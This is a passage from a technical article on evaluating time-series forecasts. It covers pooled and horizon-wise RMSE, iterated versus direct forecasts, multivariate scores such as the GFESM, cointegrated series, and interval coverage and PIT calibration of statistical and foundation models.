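Patton and Timmermann also set aside the error from estimating a model's parameters on limited data. In small samples, the inequality can fail because of this error or by chance, which a later section on measurement noise covers.

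An RMSE curve that satisfies the bound is weak evidence of good forecasts. A forecaster that always predicts the long-run mean satisfies it with an RMSE of 2.29 at every horizon, though its one-step error is more than twice the lowest achievable. In simulations where Patton and Timmermann added equal noise to optimal forecasts at every horizon, the squared-error test detected the problem in at most 16% of runs. A test of whether forecast revisions moved with the outcomes detected it in 72% to 84%.

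### Why rankings reverse

A last-value forecaster always repeats the current value. On the artificial series, its mean squared error at horizon h is 2 × 5.263 × (1 − 0.9^h), which is smaller than the long-run variance of 5.263 as long as 0.9^h exceeds one half.

| Horizon | Informed | Last value | Long-run mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 1.03 | 2.29 |
| 6 | 1.94 | 2.22 | 2.29 |
| 7 | 2.01 | 2.34 | 2.29 |
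| 24 | 2.29 | 3.11 | 2.29 |

The last-value forecaster has a lower RMSE than the long-run-mean forecaster up to horizon 6 and a higher one from horizon 7 on. Neither has a lower RMSE than the informed forecaster at any horizon. Clements and Hendry explain that a correct model gives the conditional mean at every horizon, so in large samples two models can change order only if both are misspecified, meaning that their form does not match the process that generated the data.

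Reversals also occur between two versions of the same model. An iterated forecast comes from a model fitted to one-step errors, with each forecast fed back in as data to reach longer horizons. A direct forecast comes from a model fitted separately to each horizon, for example a regression of the value six months ahead on today's values. To forecast a first-order autoregression with coefficient 0.9 at h steps ahead, the iterated method estimates 0.9 and raises the estimate to the power h, while the direct method estimates 0.9^h itself. Chevillon and Hendry (2004), in *Non-Parametric Direct Multi-step Estimation for Forecasting Economic Processes*, describe this contrast as "the powered estimate versus the estimated power".

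In Patton and Timmermann's example, the one-step regression on the latest value has a coefficient of 0.5, so the iterated two-step forecast uses 0.5² = 0.25, while the best two-step coefficient is 0.85. The two-step mean squared error is 64% of the variance for the iterated forecast and 28% for the direct one, although the two forecasts are identical one step ahead. A one-step coefficient of 0.92 would give 0.85 when squared, but minimizing one-step error gives 0.5.

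Direct forecasts pay for this robustness with noisier estimates. Marcellino, Stock and Watson (2006), in *A comparison of direct and iterated multistep AR methods*, measured the trade-off on 170 monthly US economic series from 1959 to 2002. They divided the mean squared error of the direct forecast by that of the iterated one, so a value above 1 favours iteration. The table gives averages over the series, for models that use the last four or the last twelve monthly values:

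| Series and model | 3 months | 6 months | 12 months | 24 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 170 series, 4 past values | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.05 |
| All 170 series, 12 past values | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.10 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 4 past values | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| 35 price, wage and money series, 12 past values | 1.00 | 1.01 | 1.00 | 1.04 |

With four past values, direct forecasts are slightly more accurate than iterated ones at three months and clearly less accurate at 24. For prices, wages and money, they are more accurate at every horizon, but this advantage disappears with twelve past values. Marcellino and colleagues infer that these series need a long history, so a short model is badly misspecified. This fits the simulations of Clements and Hendry, in which direct estimation helped when a model had to estimate a random-walk component and also left out a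 negative correlation between neighbouring errors. Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann, in *Variable Selection and Inference for Multiperiod Forecasting Problems*, similarly conclude from theory and simulation that iterated forecasts do better in small samples and at long horizons, and that direct forecasts may do better when the model misses part of the dynamics.

Researchers often object to iteration because errors build up when each forecast is computed from the previous one. *The Granularity Paradox* (2026) describes this growth as exponential, but that is true only if the estimated coefficient exceeds 1. Forecasting the artificial series with a coefficient of 0.95 instead of the true 0.9 adds 0.01 to the mean squared error at one step and 0.35 at 13 steps, where the increase peaks. By 24 steps the increase is down to 0.24, because the forecasts shrink towards zero. With an estimate of 1.02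 the forecasts grow without limit, and the RMSE at 24 steps is 4.19, compared with 2.29 for the true coefficient.

Neural networks can avoid the feedback by forecasting all horizons in a single pass. *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting* (2026) tests nine designs this way, at horizons of 4 and 24 steps. *To See Far, Look Close* (2026) proposes a compromise in which the network forecasts several steps at once, then uses them as input for the next block.

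Iteration can also help a nonlinear model, because applying a nonlinear function repeatedly produces a more complex function with the same number of parameters. Green, Day and colleagues (2025), in *Epistemic Error Decomposition for Multi-step Time Series Forecasting*, trained very small networks to forecast two steps ahead on ETTm1, a standard set of electricity-transformer measurements. The iterated networks had lower test errors than the direct ones, but their results varied more between training runs. The experiment covers one dataset and one horizon, so it shows only that the usual expectation of more bias and less variance from iteration can fail.

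### One RMSE for all horizons

Many results tables pool the squared errors from all horizons into one RMSE, as Neupane's "h7" column does for days 1 to 7. Long horizons have larger errors, so they dominate the total. For a random walk, the mean squared errors at horizons 1 to 24 are proportional to 1, 2, 3, ..., 24, so horizons 13 to 24 contribute 74% of the total and horizon 1 contributes 0.3%.

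In the artificial series, the long-run-mean forecaster's RMSE is 2.3 times the informed forecaster's at the first step. Pooled over 24 horizons, it is only 10% higher (2.29 against 2.08), and over 96 horizons the gap would shrink to 2%. The last-value forecaster has a pooled RMSE of 2.63, although one step ahead it is almost as good as the informed forecaster. Someone who needed a forecast one step ahead and used the pooled score to choose between the last value and the long-run mean would therefore pick the long-run mean, which has more than twice the error at that step.

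Dividing the squared error at each horizon by that of a simple benchmark gives the horizons more equal weight. Suppose model A matches the best possible forecast of a random walk at horizons 1 to 12 and has a 5% higher RMSE at horizons 13 to 24. Model B matches the best forecast everywhere except at horizon 1, where its RMSE is twice as high. The pooled RMSE is 3.67 for A and 3.55 for B, so B looks better. If we instead divide each model's squared error by that of the last-value forecast at each horizon and average the ratios, we get 1.05 for A and 1.13 for B, so A looks better. Neither weighting suits every user. A grid operator scheduling tomorrow's power plants needs the error at horizon 1, which is available if RMSE is reported separately for each horizon.

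## RMSE over several variables

Pooling errors over several variables raises the same weighting problem as pooling them over horizons, and the variables may also have different units. The simplest total, the trace MSE, adds up the mean squared errors of all the variables at one horizon. It is the trace, or sum of the diagonal, of a matrix with one row and one column per variable, in which each cell holds the average product of two variables' errors. The trace MSE leaves out the off-diagonal cells, which show whether errors on different variables tend to occur together.

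Christoffersen and Diebold (1996), in *Cointegration and Long-Horizon Forecasting*, treat the trace MSE as one member of a family. For two variables with errors e₁ and e₂, the family is the average of

w₁e₁² + w₂e₂² + 2w₁₂e₁e₂

where the tester chooses the weights. The trace MSE sets w₁ and w₂ to 1 and w₁₂ to 0.

### Units and weights

Suppose two models forecast temperature and air pressure at a weather station. Model A has an RMSE of 1 °C for temperature and 3 hectopascals (hPa) for pressure, and model B has 2 °C and 2 hPa. Model B has the lower trace MSE, 4 + 4 = 8 against 1 + 9 = 10. If the tester records temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, the temperature errors grow by a factor of 1.8, and model A has the lower trace MSE, 12.24 against 16.96.

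Even when variables share a unit, those with larger values can dominate RMSE. If one household uses 100 kWh a day and another uses 10, and a model misses both by 20%, the squared errors are 400 and 4. *Error Measures for Generalizing about Forecasting Methods* (Armstrong and Collopy, 1992) cites a 1982 survey of 145 forecasting experts in which practitioners still chose RMSE more often than any other measure for comparing methods across series.

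Testers usually remove the units by dividing each variable's mean squared error by a yardstick for that variable. One yardstick is the variance of the variable in the training data. Another is the mean squared error of a naive forecast on the training data, which leads to the RMSSE described earlier. Suppose the training data have standard deviations of 8 °C and 10 hPa, and the last-value forecast has RMSEs of 2.5 °C and 6 hPa:

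| Scaling | Model A | Model B | Squared hPa that count as much as one squared °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (°C and hPa) | 10.00 | 8.00 | 1.00 |
| None (°F and hPa) | 12.24 | 16.96 | 3.24 |
| Training variance | 0.1056 | 0.1025 | 1.56 |
| Naive forecast's squared error | 0.41 | 0.75 | 5.76 |

Choosing a scaling means choosing how much weight each variable gets. Model A scores better whenever one squared degree counts for more than 1.67 squared hectopascals, which is true under one of the two standard scalings but not the other. Someone who knows the consequences of errors in each variable can set the weights directly, for example by giving temperature more weight if it drives heating demand.

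Both yardsticks can also distort how much each series counts. The training variance of a random walk grows with the length of the record. With noise of standard deviation 1 and n observations, it averages about n/6, so extending the record from 600 to 1,200 days roughly halves the weight of that series' squared errors. The naive yardstick gives too much weight to a series that barely moved during training. Suppose one of 38 homes stood empty during training, with a naive RMSE of 0.1 kWh, and the model's RMSE rose to 5 kWh after a family moved in. The home's scaled squared error is then 2,500. If each of the other 37 homes scores 1, that home supplies 98.5% of the total. Forecasting benchmarks differ in which yardstick they use, as a later section describes.

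Franses (2015), in *A note on the Mean Absolute Scaled Error*, supports Hyndman and Koehler's 2006 proposal to make MASE the standard measure of forecast accuracy, because it satisfies the conditions of the usual test for equal accuracy and several other measures do not.

Another option is to take the ratio of the two models' RMSEs for each variable and average the ratios. Model A's RMSE is 0.5 times model B's for temperature and 1.5 times for pressure, which averages to 1, a tie. With model A as the benchmark, model B's ratios are 2 and 0.67, which average to 1.33, so model B looks a third worse. The geometric mean, here the square root of the product of the two ratios, avoids this contradiction. It gives 0.87 with model B as the benchmark and the reciprocal, 1.15, with model A as the benchmark. Ranking by the geometric mean is the same as ranking by the product of the RMSEs, which is 3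 for model A and 4 for model B. A change of units multiplies both products by the same factor, so it cannot change the winner. However, halving an error counts equally for every variable, even one whose errors were already too small to matter.

### Levels, changes and combinations

Even for one variable in fixed units, the RMSE ranking of two models can depend on whether they are scored on the variable's values or on its changes. Suppose both models' errors have mean zero. Model A's errors at steps 1 and 2 are always identical and have variance 1, while model B's are independent and have variance 0.81, so model B has the lower RMSE on the values. The error in forecasting the change from step 1 to step 2 is the second error minus the first. This is always 0 for model A and has variance 0.81 + 0.81 = 1.62 for model B, so model A has the lower RMSE on the change.

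| Quantity scored | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Level at step 1 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Level at step 2 | 1 | 0.81 |
| Change from step 1 to step 2 | 0 | 1.62 |
| Sum for the two levels | 2 | 1.62 |
| Sum for the first level and the change | 1 | 2.43 |

Model A predicts the shape of the path exactly but gets its level wrong. It has a lower RMSE than model B on the change and a higher RMSE on the levels, although the two levels contain the same information as the first level and the change, since either pair can be computed from the other.

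Clements and Hendry (1993), in *On the limitations of comparing mean squared forecast errors*, show that rewriting a linear model from levels into changes leaves its forecasts the same but can alter the ranking by mean squared error. One method can have the lowest error on levels but lose to a second method on changes, to a third on combinations of variables that stay close together over time, and to a fourth on other combinations.

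The same reversal can occur between variables. Suppose model A forecasts electricity demand in two regions with error variance 1 in each and a correlation of −0.5 between the errors, while model B has independent errors with variance 0.9. Model B is better in each region, but model A's errors partly cancel in the total, where its error variance is 1 against 1.8 for model B. A grid operator who has to match total demand should prefer model A.

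Reversals are impossible only when one model has the lower mean squared error for every linear combination of the forecast quantities. In *Evaluating Multi-Step System Forecasts with Relatively Few Forecast-Error Observations*, Hendry and Martinez (2016) express this as the requirement that the other model's full error matrix minus the better model's be positive definite.

### The determinant as a single score

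Clements and Hendry's remedy is to use the whole error matrix. For each forecast origin, the tester stacks the errors for all K variables and all H horizons into one column of K × H numbers. The average product of every pair of entries, taken over the origins, fills a square matrix with K × H rows. The score is the determinant of this matrix, known as the GFESM (generalized forecast-error second moment), and lower is better. For two errors it is

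GFESM = (first mean squared error) × (second mean squared error) − (average product of the errors)²

In the two-step example, the determinant is 1 × 1 − 1² = 0 for model A and 0.81 × 0.81 − 0 = 0.656 for model B. Using the first level and the change gives the same values: 1 × 0 − 0 = 0 for model A and 0.81 × 1.62 − 0.81² = 0.656 for model B. Converting levels into changes never alters the determinant, and a change of units multiplies every model's determinant by the same factor. When the errors are uncorrelated, the determinant is the product of the mean squared errors, so it extends the unit-free ranking by products to correlated errors.

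Martinez (2017), in *Testing for Differences in Path Forecast Accuracy*, reinterprets the GFESM as a measure of how well a model forecasts a whole path, meaning the trajectory over all horizons. The determinant is the product of the variance of the step-1 error, the variance left in the step-2 error once the step-1 error is known, and so on for later steps. These factors are both 0.81 for model B, and 1 and 0 for model A, whose first error determines its second. If the path errors are normal, the errors of the model with the lowest determinant also have the highest likelihood under a normal distribution fitted to them.

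Martinez compared the Federal Reserve staff's Greenbook forecasts with those of four economic models. The Greenbook's inflation forecasts were better both at single horizons and over paths. Its interest rate forecasts were clearly better at single horizons, but the models' path forecasts still added value.

A model can have a low determinant and still forecast levels poorly. In the two-step example, model A would score a perfect 0 even if its identical errors had variance 10,000. Martinez found a milder version of this problem in simulations with two variables, four horizons and 200 forecasts. His determinant-based test was worse than a test on summed squared errors at detecting that one model was more biased than another. It was better at detecting differences in error variance, and much better at detecting differences in how errors at successive horizons were related.

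The *Journal of Forecasting* followed the 1993 paper with thirty pages of responses from twelve econometricians, *On the Limitations of Comparing Mean Square Forecast Errors: Commentary* (Baillie, Diebold and colleagues, 1993). One of them, Engle, objected that the GFESM gives too much weight to one-step errors. The artificial series from the earlier sections, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + noise, shows what this means:

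| Forecaster | Pooled RMSE, horizons 1 to 24 | GFESM, horizon 1 | GFESM, horizons 1 to 24 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 2.08 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Last value | 2.63 | 1.05 | 2.26 |
| Long-run mean | 2.29 | 5.26 | 5.26 |

The GFESM penalizes the long-run-mean forecaster only for its poor first step, because once its first error is known, each later error contains only one new shock, just as the informed forecaster's errors do. The last-value forecaster therefore ranks ahead of the long-run-mean forecaster on the GFESM and behind it on pooled RMSE. The two would tie on the GFESM only if the path had 81 steps.

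Clements and Hendry replied that one-step errors determine the ranking only if the parameters are known and the error variance is constant, and another commentator, Schmidt, made the same point. Hendry and Martinez add that in this ideal case a ranking by the trace also depends only on one-step errors. The table partly supports Clements and Hendry's reply, since the last-value forecaster's GFESM grows with the horizon, but slowly.

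Armstrong and Fildes (1995), in *On the Selection of Error Measures for Comparisons Among Forecasting Methods*, argued that a ranking's stability under linear transformations is only one criterion among several, that the supporting simulation had no obvious relation to real data, and that earlier empirical studies had shown squared error to be a poor basis for comparing methods. The two-step example supports the first point, because someone who needs only the levels should choose model B, although the GFESM favours model A. Martinez's interpretation gives a better reason to use the determinant, but only for people who need the path.

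The GFESM also needs many forecasts. If there are fewer forecast origins than rows in the matrix, the determinant is zero for every model, as Granger first pointed out. Neupane's test has 38 homes and 30 horizons, which would make 1,140 rows, but only 48 origins. Hendry and Martinez list studies that came close to the limit or passed it. In one of these, Hoffman and Rasche had 80 rows and as few as 28 forecasts, and got around the problem by setting all correlations between different variables' errors to zero.

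Hendry and Martinez propose another solution. They use one part of the forecasts to find the directions in which the errors vary, and the rest to measure how much they vary in each direction. In simulated data with two variables, four horizons and six forecasts, the true score (the determinant after taking the root for four horizons) averaged 1.21, while the ordinary estimate was 0. Their method gave 1.09 with a small first part, 0.35 with a medium one and 0.02 with a large one, so the result depends heavily on the split. The score is also no longer exactly invariant to re-expressing the data, and that invariance was the original reason for using the determinant.

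### A random walk and its noisy companion

The choice of score matters especially for series that wander but stay close to each other, such as short-term and long-term interest rates. Econometricians call two such series cointegrated: each is non-stationary, but some combination of them is stationary. Christoffersen and Diebold work through the simplest case:

x(t) = x(t−1) + shock

y(t) = x(t) + noise

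Series x is a random walk, and y is x plus noise. The random walk's shocks and the noise are independent, and both have variance 1 in this example. The difference y − x is the noise, so it is stationary.

A joint forecaster who sees both series uses the current value of x as the forecast for both at every horizon. The error variance h steps ahead is h for x and h + 1 for y, because y also contains fresh noise at the target date. The trace MSE is therefore 2h + 1.

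Now suppose the forecaster handles each series separately. The forecast of x does not change, since the past of y adds nothing once x is known. To forecast y, however, the forecaster has to estimate the current value of x from the past of y alone. The best estimate is an exponentially weighted average that gives the latest value of y a weight of 0.618 and each earlier value 0.382 times the weight of the one after it. This estimate has an error variance of 0.618, which adds to the MSE for y at every horizon, so the trace MSE becomes 2h + 1.618.

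The error variance for the gap y − x is 1 for the joint forecaster, who always forecasts a gap of 0, and 1.618 for the separate forecasts.

| Horizon | Trace MSE, joint | Trace MSE, separate | Ratio | Ratio of error variances for y − x |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 3.618 | 1.21 | 1.618 |
| 6 | 13 | 13.618 | 1.05 | 1.618 |
| 24 | 49 | 49.618 | 1.01 | 1.618 |
| 100 | 201 | 201.618 | 1.003 | 1.618 |

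Knowing the link between the series lowers the trace MSE by 0.618 at every horizon, but the error from accumulated shocks in x grows without limit, so the reduction becomes negligible in comparison. Christoffersen and Diebold prove that the ratio of trace MSEs tends to 1 for cointegrated systems in general. The current gap between the series helps to predict how they will move only while the gap closes, and the best long-run forecast of the gap is its average, whatever its current size. Before Christoffersen and Diebold's work, many economists expected the link to help most with long-run forecasts, because it holds in the long run.

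Separate forecasts do not drift apart without limit either. The error variance for the gap between the two series stays finite for both methods, because the series stay together whether or not the forecaster uses that fact.

Christoffersen and Diebold suggest a score that combines both aims by adding the mean squared error for the gap to the mean squared error for the latest one-step change in x. For this pair, the joint forecasts score 1 + 1 = 2 and the separate forecasts score 1.618 + 1 = 2.618, so the ratio is 1.31 at every horizon. The tester has to know which combination is stationary to use this score, but not to use the determinant of the two-variable error matrix. At horizon h, the determinant is h for the joint forecasts and 1.618h for the separate ones, so it shows the full advantage at any horizon.

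The choice of score can matter even more for stocks and flows. A firm's production and sales stay close together, and the running total of the gap between them is its inventory, which also tends to move with sales. Siliverstovs, Engsted and Haldrup (2002), in *Long-run forecasting in multicointegrated systems*, compare joint and separate forecasts of such a system with known parameters. The separate forecasts catch up at long horizons on trace MSE, but the joint forecasts stay ahead on Christoffersen and Diebold's score. Their lead grows with the horizon on a score that also includes the link between inventories and sales.

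### Testing for useful links between series

Many multivariate models are said to exploit links between series. Such a model may do so and still have almost the same pooled RMSE at long horizons as a model that treats each series separately, as the pair x and y shows. A lower RMSE does not confirm that the model exploits these links, because the two models may differ in other ways.

Economists made this second mistake with cointegration. In 1987 simulations, Engle and Yoo found that a model with the cointegrating link built in was more accurate at long horizons than a vector autoregression, which regresses each series on the past values of all of them. Christoffersen and Diebold point out that the more accurate model also had the random-walk behaviour built in, while the vector autoregression had to estimate it. In small samples such estimates tend to make the series look stationary, so the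 long-run forecasts drift towards a mean that doesn't exist. Christoffersen and Diebold repeated the comparison with samples of 100 observations, this time against a model fitted to the changes in the series, which has the random walks built in but not the link. This model did just as well as the cointegrated one on trace MSE at long horizons, but worse at every horizon on their own score.

A fairer test compares a model's RMSE with and without the other series as input. *Beyond RMSE and Granger Gain* (2026) takes the logarithm of the ratio of the two RMSEs at each horizon and averages it over the horizons. Applied to forecasts of y over 24 horizons, with and without x, this gives an average gain of 0.034, which means that leaving out x raises the RMSE by about 3.5%. The increase is 14% one step ahead and 1.2% at 24 steps, so the gains at each horizon are more informative than the average.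 The RMSE on the gap, which is 27% higher without the link at every horizon, is more informative still.

Using a link can also make forecasts worse if the link changes. Suppose that the gap between y and x jumps permanently from 0 to 3 just before the forecast origin. A joint forecaster who still expects a gap of 0 has a mean squared error of h + 1 + 9 for y, while repeating the last value of y gives h + 2. One step ahead, that is 11 against 3. In this example, repeating the last value has the lower error after any jump larger than one standard deviation of the noise. Clements and Hendry (1995), in *Macro-Economic Forecasting and Modelling*, derive the general result that, after a shift in the long-run relationship, a model with the link built in keeps pulling its forecasts towards the old relationship, whereas forecasts from a model of the changes can remain unbiased.

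## What interval coverage measures

Interval coverage is the share of outcomes that fall inside their forecast intervals. If a model's 90% intervals contain 83 of 100 outcomes, its coverage is 83%, seven percentage points below the nominal level. Forecasters call a model overconfident when its coverage is below the nominal level and underconfident when it is above, as with 90% intervals that contain 97% of outcomes and so overstate the uncertainty. Coverage depends on the interval limits and RMSE does not, so two models with identical RMSE can have very different coverage.

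### Five forecasters with 90% intervals

The artificial series, y(t) = 0.9 y(t−1) + noise, already has three forecasters: informed, long-run-mean (always 0 ± 3.77) and fixed-width (the informed point forecast ± 1.645). Two more help show what coverage may not reveal.

The compromise forecaster issues the informed point forecast ± 3.44 at every horizon. The trivial forecaster ignores the data. At each origin, it issues an interval from minus infinity to plus infinity with probability 0.9 and an empty interval otherwise.

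| Forecaster | RMSE at horizon 1 | Coverage at horizon 1 | Horizon 6 | Horizon 24 | Horizons 1 to 24 pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed | 1.00 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Long-run mean | 2.29 | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| Fixed-width | 1.00 | 90% | 60% | 53% | 58% |
| Compromise | 1.00 | 99.9% | 92% | 87% | 90% |
| Trivial | none | 90% | 90% | 90% | 90% |

The long-run-mean forecaster has perfect coverage at every horizon because its intervals are wide enough to account for not using the current value. However, its error one step ahead is 2.3 times the lowest achievable. The fixed-width forecaster has the lowest achievable RMSE at every horizon, but its intervals miss 40% of outcomes six steps ahead and 47% at 24 steps, because its errors grow with the horizon while its intervals stay the same width.

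The trivial forecaster covers 90% of outcomes on any series, but its intervals are useless. *Beyond Accuracy* (Adler, Chang and colleagues, 2025) makes the milder point that a model that issues the overall distribution of the series, whatever its inputs, is calibrated but not useful. Telling such forecasters apart from good ones requires a measure of interval width, which the next section introduces.

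### Checking every level at once

The coverage of a central 90% interval tests a predictive distribution at only two points, its 5% and 95% quantiles. Intervals at other levels, such as 50% or 80%, could still have the wrong coverage.

The probability integral transform (PIT) checks them all together. It is the probability that the predictive distribution assigned to values at or below the outcome:

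PIT = F(y), where F is the forecast's cumulative distribution function and y is the outcome

Suppose the artificial series is at 3. The informed forecaster's distribution for the next step is normal with mean 2.7 and standard deviation 1. If the outcome is 4.0, its PIT is 0.90, because the forecaster gave a 90% chance to a value of 4.0 or less. An outcome lies inside the central 90% interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.05 and 0.95, and inside the central 50% interval exactly when its PIT is between 0.25 and 0.75.

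If the predictive distributions are right, one outcome in ten has a PIT below 0.1, one in ten has a PIT between 0.1 and 0.2, and so on, so a histogram of the PITs is flat apart from chance variation. If the histogram is not flat, its shape helps to identify the fault. The table shows the share of outcomes in each fifth of the PIT scale, assuming that each forecaster's distribution is normal and matches its 90% interval. The last row adds a forecaster whose one-step point forecasts are always 1 too high and whose half-width is 2.28.

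| Forecaster | 0–0.2 | 0.2–0.4 | 0.4–0.6 | 0.6–0.8 | 0.8–1 | Coverage of 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Informed, any horizon | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% | 90% |
| Fixed-width, horizon 6 | 33% | 12% | 10% | 12% | 33% | 60% |
| Compromise, horizon 1 | 4% | 26% | 40% | 26% | 4% | 99.9% |
| Always 1 too high, horizon 1 | 43% | 31% | 17% | 7% | 2% | 90% |

Distributions that are too narrow put too many outcomes at both ends of the histogram, which gives a U shape. Distributions that are too wide give a hump in the middle, and a biased forecast gives a slope. The biased forecaster has the correct 90% coverage because its intervals are wide enough to make up for the bias, but almost all of its misses fall below the interval. If someone used only the upper limit, for example to decide how much stock to hold, outcomes would exceed it about once in 2,000 forecasts instead of once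 in 20.

The long-run-mean forecaster's histogram is flat at every horizon, just like the informed forecaster's. A flat histogram therefore shows that the stated probabilities are right on average, but not that the forecaster used the available information.

### Misses that the past cannot predict

The long-run-mean forecaster's misses come in clusters because the series moves slowly. Its one-step-ahead interval contains 99.98% of outcomes when the series is at 0, 86% when it is at 3, and 36% when it is at 4.6, two long-run standard deviations from the mean. The interval misses 64% of the time after a miss and 4% of the time after a hit. Its overall miss rate is 10%.

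Peter Christoffersen, an econometrician, turned this into a criterion. Write 1 for an outcome inside its interval and 0 for one outside, so that the forecasts produce a sequence of hits and misses. For one-step-ahead 90% intervals, he required that

- the overall probability of a hit is 90%, and
- the probability of a hit is still 90% given everything known at the forecast origin, so the past does not help to predict the misses.

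Together, the two conditions mean that hits occur independently, each with a probability of 90%. Christoffersen (1998), in *Evaluating Interval Forecasts*, objected that most earlier work tested only the overall rate. That work implicitly assumed that the error variance was constant even when it clearly was not. In the artificial series, the informed forecaster meets both conditions one step ahead, and the long-run-mean forecaster meets only the first.

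The general principle, which Diebold (2018) calls a golden rule in *Peter Christoffersen and Forecast Evaluation*, is that nobody should be able to forecast the errors of an optimal forecast. The error of a point forecast is the outcome minus the forecast, and the error of an interval forecast is whether the outcome falls inside the interval (a hit) or outside it (a miss). Diebold recalls that the right notion of error for a whole distribution was hard to find at first, and turned out to be the probability integral transform (PIT).

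Diebold, Gunther and Tay (1998), in *Evaluating Density Forecasts with Applications to Financial Risk Management*, prove that if one-step-ahead predictive distributions are correct, their probability integral transforms (PITs) are independent and uniform between 0 and 1. A tester should therefore check both the PIT histogram and the dependence between successive PITs. For the long-run-mean forecaster, the correlation between neighbouring one-step PITs is 0.89.

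Their simulation shows why both checks matter. They generated 8,000 daily returns with changing volatility and heavier tails than a normal distribution, estimated their models on the first 4,000 and tested on the rest:

| Forecast issued each day | PIT histogram | Dependence between PITs |
|---|---|---|
| Standard normal distribution | Too many outcomes in the middle and at both ends | Strong, through the volatility |
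| Overall distribution of the first 4,000 returns | Almost flat | Strong, through the volatility |
| Changing volatility, normal tails | Slight excess in the middle and at both ends | None visible |
| Changing volatility, heavy tails (the true model) | Flat | None visible |

The forecast in the second row corresponds to the long-run-mean forecaster. Someone who checked only the histogram would rate it above the forecast in the third row, which tracks volatility well but has slightly wrong tails. Volatile days produce PITs near 0 or 1 and tend to follow one another, so the dependence appears in the squared distance of each PIT from the average PIT. The PITs themselves need not be correlated, so Diebold and his co-authors recommend checking their powers for correlation as well.

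Forecasts more than one step ahead have to meet a weaker condition. When the informed forecaster predicts six steps ahead, two successive errors share five of their six shocks, so its misses cluster even though its intervals are perfect. Askanazi, Diebold and colleagues (2018) state in *On the Comparison of Interval Forecasts* that hits at horizon h may depend on each other only if they are fewer than h steps apart. Diebold, Gunther and Tay suggest splitting the sequence accordingly. With two-step forecasts from every origin, the odd-numbered PITs should be independent of each other, and so should the even-numbered ones.

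Clustered misses also occur in forecasts from current foundation models. Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, examined 80% intervals from Chronos, Moirai 2 and TimesFM 2.5 on several real series. Overall coverage was often close to 80%, but coverage over shorter windows alternated between too high and too low. In forecasts of daily bicycle-sharing rentals 16 steps ahead, the models' errors were larger in summer, when demand peaks, and coverage over 100 consecutive forecasts fell below 60% in some periods. An operator relying on overall coverage would not have seen that the intervals were least reliable in the busiest season.

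### Pooled, horizon-wise and conditional coverage

When coverage is averaged over forecasts, errors from intervals that are too wide can cancel errors from intervals that are too narrow. Whether a tester sees these errors depends on how finely the tester divides the forecasts.

Pooled coverage is the share of observations, across all horizons, that fall inside their prediction intervals. The compromise forecaster has a pooled coverage of 90% over 24 horizons because its intervals are too wide at short horizons and too narrow at long ones, and the two errors offset each other. Horizon-wise coverage, computed separately for each horizon, shows both errors.

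*Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* gives a more extreme case from real data, in which Moirai-Small forecast hourly traffic speeds in Seattle for the next 48 hours. Pooled over the 48 horizons, the share of outcomes below each predicted quantile differed from the stated level by less than one percentage point on average. At single horizons, the difference reached 38 points. It varied with the hour of the day, so errors at some hours offset errors at others in the pooled result, but they would not offset for someone planning for a particular hour of the next day.

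Horizon-wise coverage can hide differences between forecasts at the same horizon. Conditional coverage groups forecasts by something known when the model issues them, such as the predicted quantile itself. When a model predicts similar 10% quantiles, 10% of outcomes should fall below them. Moirai-Small's forecasts of hourly air pollution looked well calibrated at each horizon, with an average error of about three percentage points. But 26% of outcomes fell below the predicted 10% quantile when that quantile was in the highest fifth of its forecasts, and only 2% did when it was in the lowest fifth. The model's lower limit was therefore too high when it predicted a pollution peak and too low when it predicted clean air.

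The study proves that the average calibration error never decreases as the division gets finer, because the absolute value of an average never exceeds the average of the absolute values. Pooled error is therefore at most the average horizon-wise error, which is at most the average conditional error.

Checking coverage conditional on the forecast and checking the hit sequence can lead to opposite conclusions. The long-run-mean forecaster always issues the same interval, so its coverage conditional on that interval is still 90%, and its fault shows up only in the hit sequence. The trivial forecaster's hits are independent with probability 90%, so a test of the hit sequence detects no problem, but its coverage is 100% when the interval is unbounded and 0% when it is empty. Christoffersen's second condition rules out both forecasters in principle, because the issued interval is part of what is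 known at the origin, but a test that uses only past hits does not apply the condition in full.

The coverage of a perfect forecast can differ from the nominal level when one value, often zero, has a substantial probability. In the intermittent-demand process described earlier, demand is zero in 70% of periods. The true 10% quantile is 0 and the true 90% quantile is 6, so the perfect central 80% interval runs from 0 to 6 and contains 93.6% of outcomes. No whole-number limits would give exactly 80% with 10% on either side. Solar power at night is the extreme case, because all its quantiles are zero and a perfect forecast covers every outcome at every level. For such series, testers should compare a model's coverage with the best available estimate of what the true distribution would achieve, rather than with the nominal level.

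### A scale for calibration error

Recent studies of foundation models summarize coverage with the probabilistic calibration error. At each of the quantile levels 0.1, 0.2, ..., 0.9, the tester takes the share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile and subtracts the level. The calibration error is the average size of these nine differences:

calibration error = (1/9) Σ | share of outcomes at or below the predicted quantile − level |

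It is 0 for perfect calibration and 50 percentage points if every outcome lies on the same side of all the predicted quantiles.

Calibration errors look smaller than the corresponding errors in interval coverage because the quantiles near the median count as much as the outer ones but hardly move when a distribution is too narrow. In the artificial series, the fixed-width forecaster's calibration error is 9.5 points at horizon 6 and 11.3 points at horizon 24, while the coverage of its 90% interval is too low by 30 and 37 points. If a normal forecast has the right centre but its errors are 1.38 times as spread out as it states, its calibration error is 5 points and its 80% interval contains 65% of outcomes.

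### Five foundation models and two baselines

Adler and colleagues applied this measure to five foundation models (Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0, TimesFM, TiRex and YingLong) and two baselines fitted to each dataset, the classical statistical model ARIMA and the neural network N-BEATS. The models forecast 64 steps ahead on six datasets, ranging from second-by-second heart rates to monthly US patent counts. The table gives pooled calibration errors in percentage points.

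| Dataset | Five foundation models | N-BEATS | ARIMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Online reviews, hourly | 1.2–1.5 | 6.1 | 17.6 |
| Shop sales, daily | 3.1–5.2 | 10.8 | 13.1 |
| Blood glucose, every 5 minutes | 3.1–5.0 | 9.2 | 14.1 |
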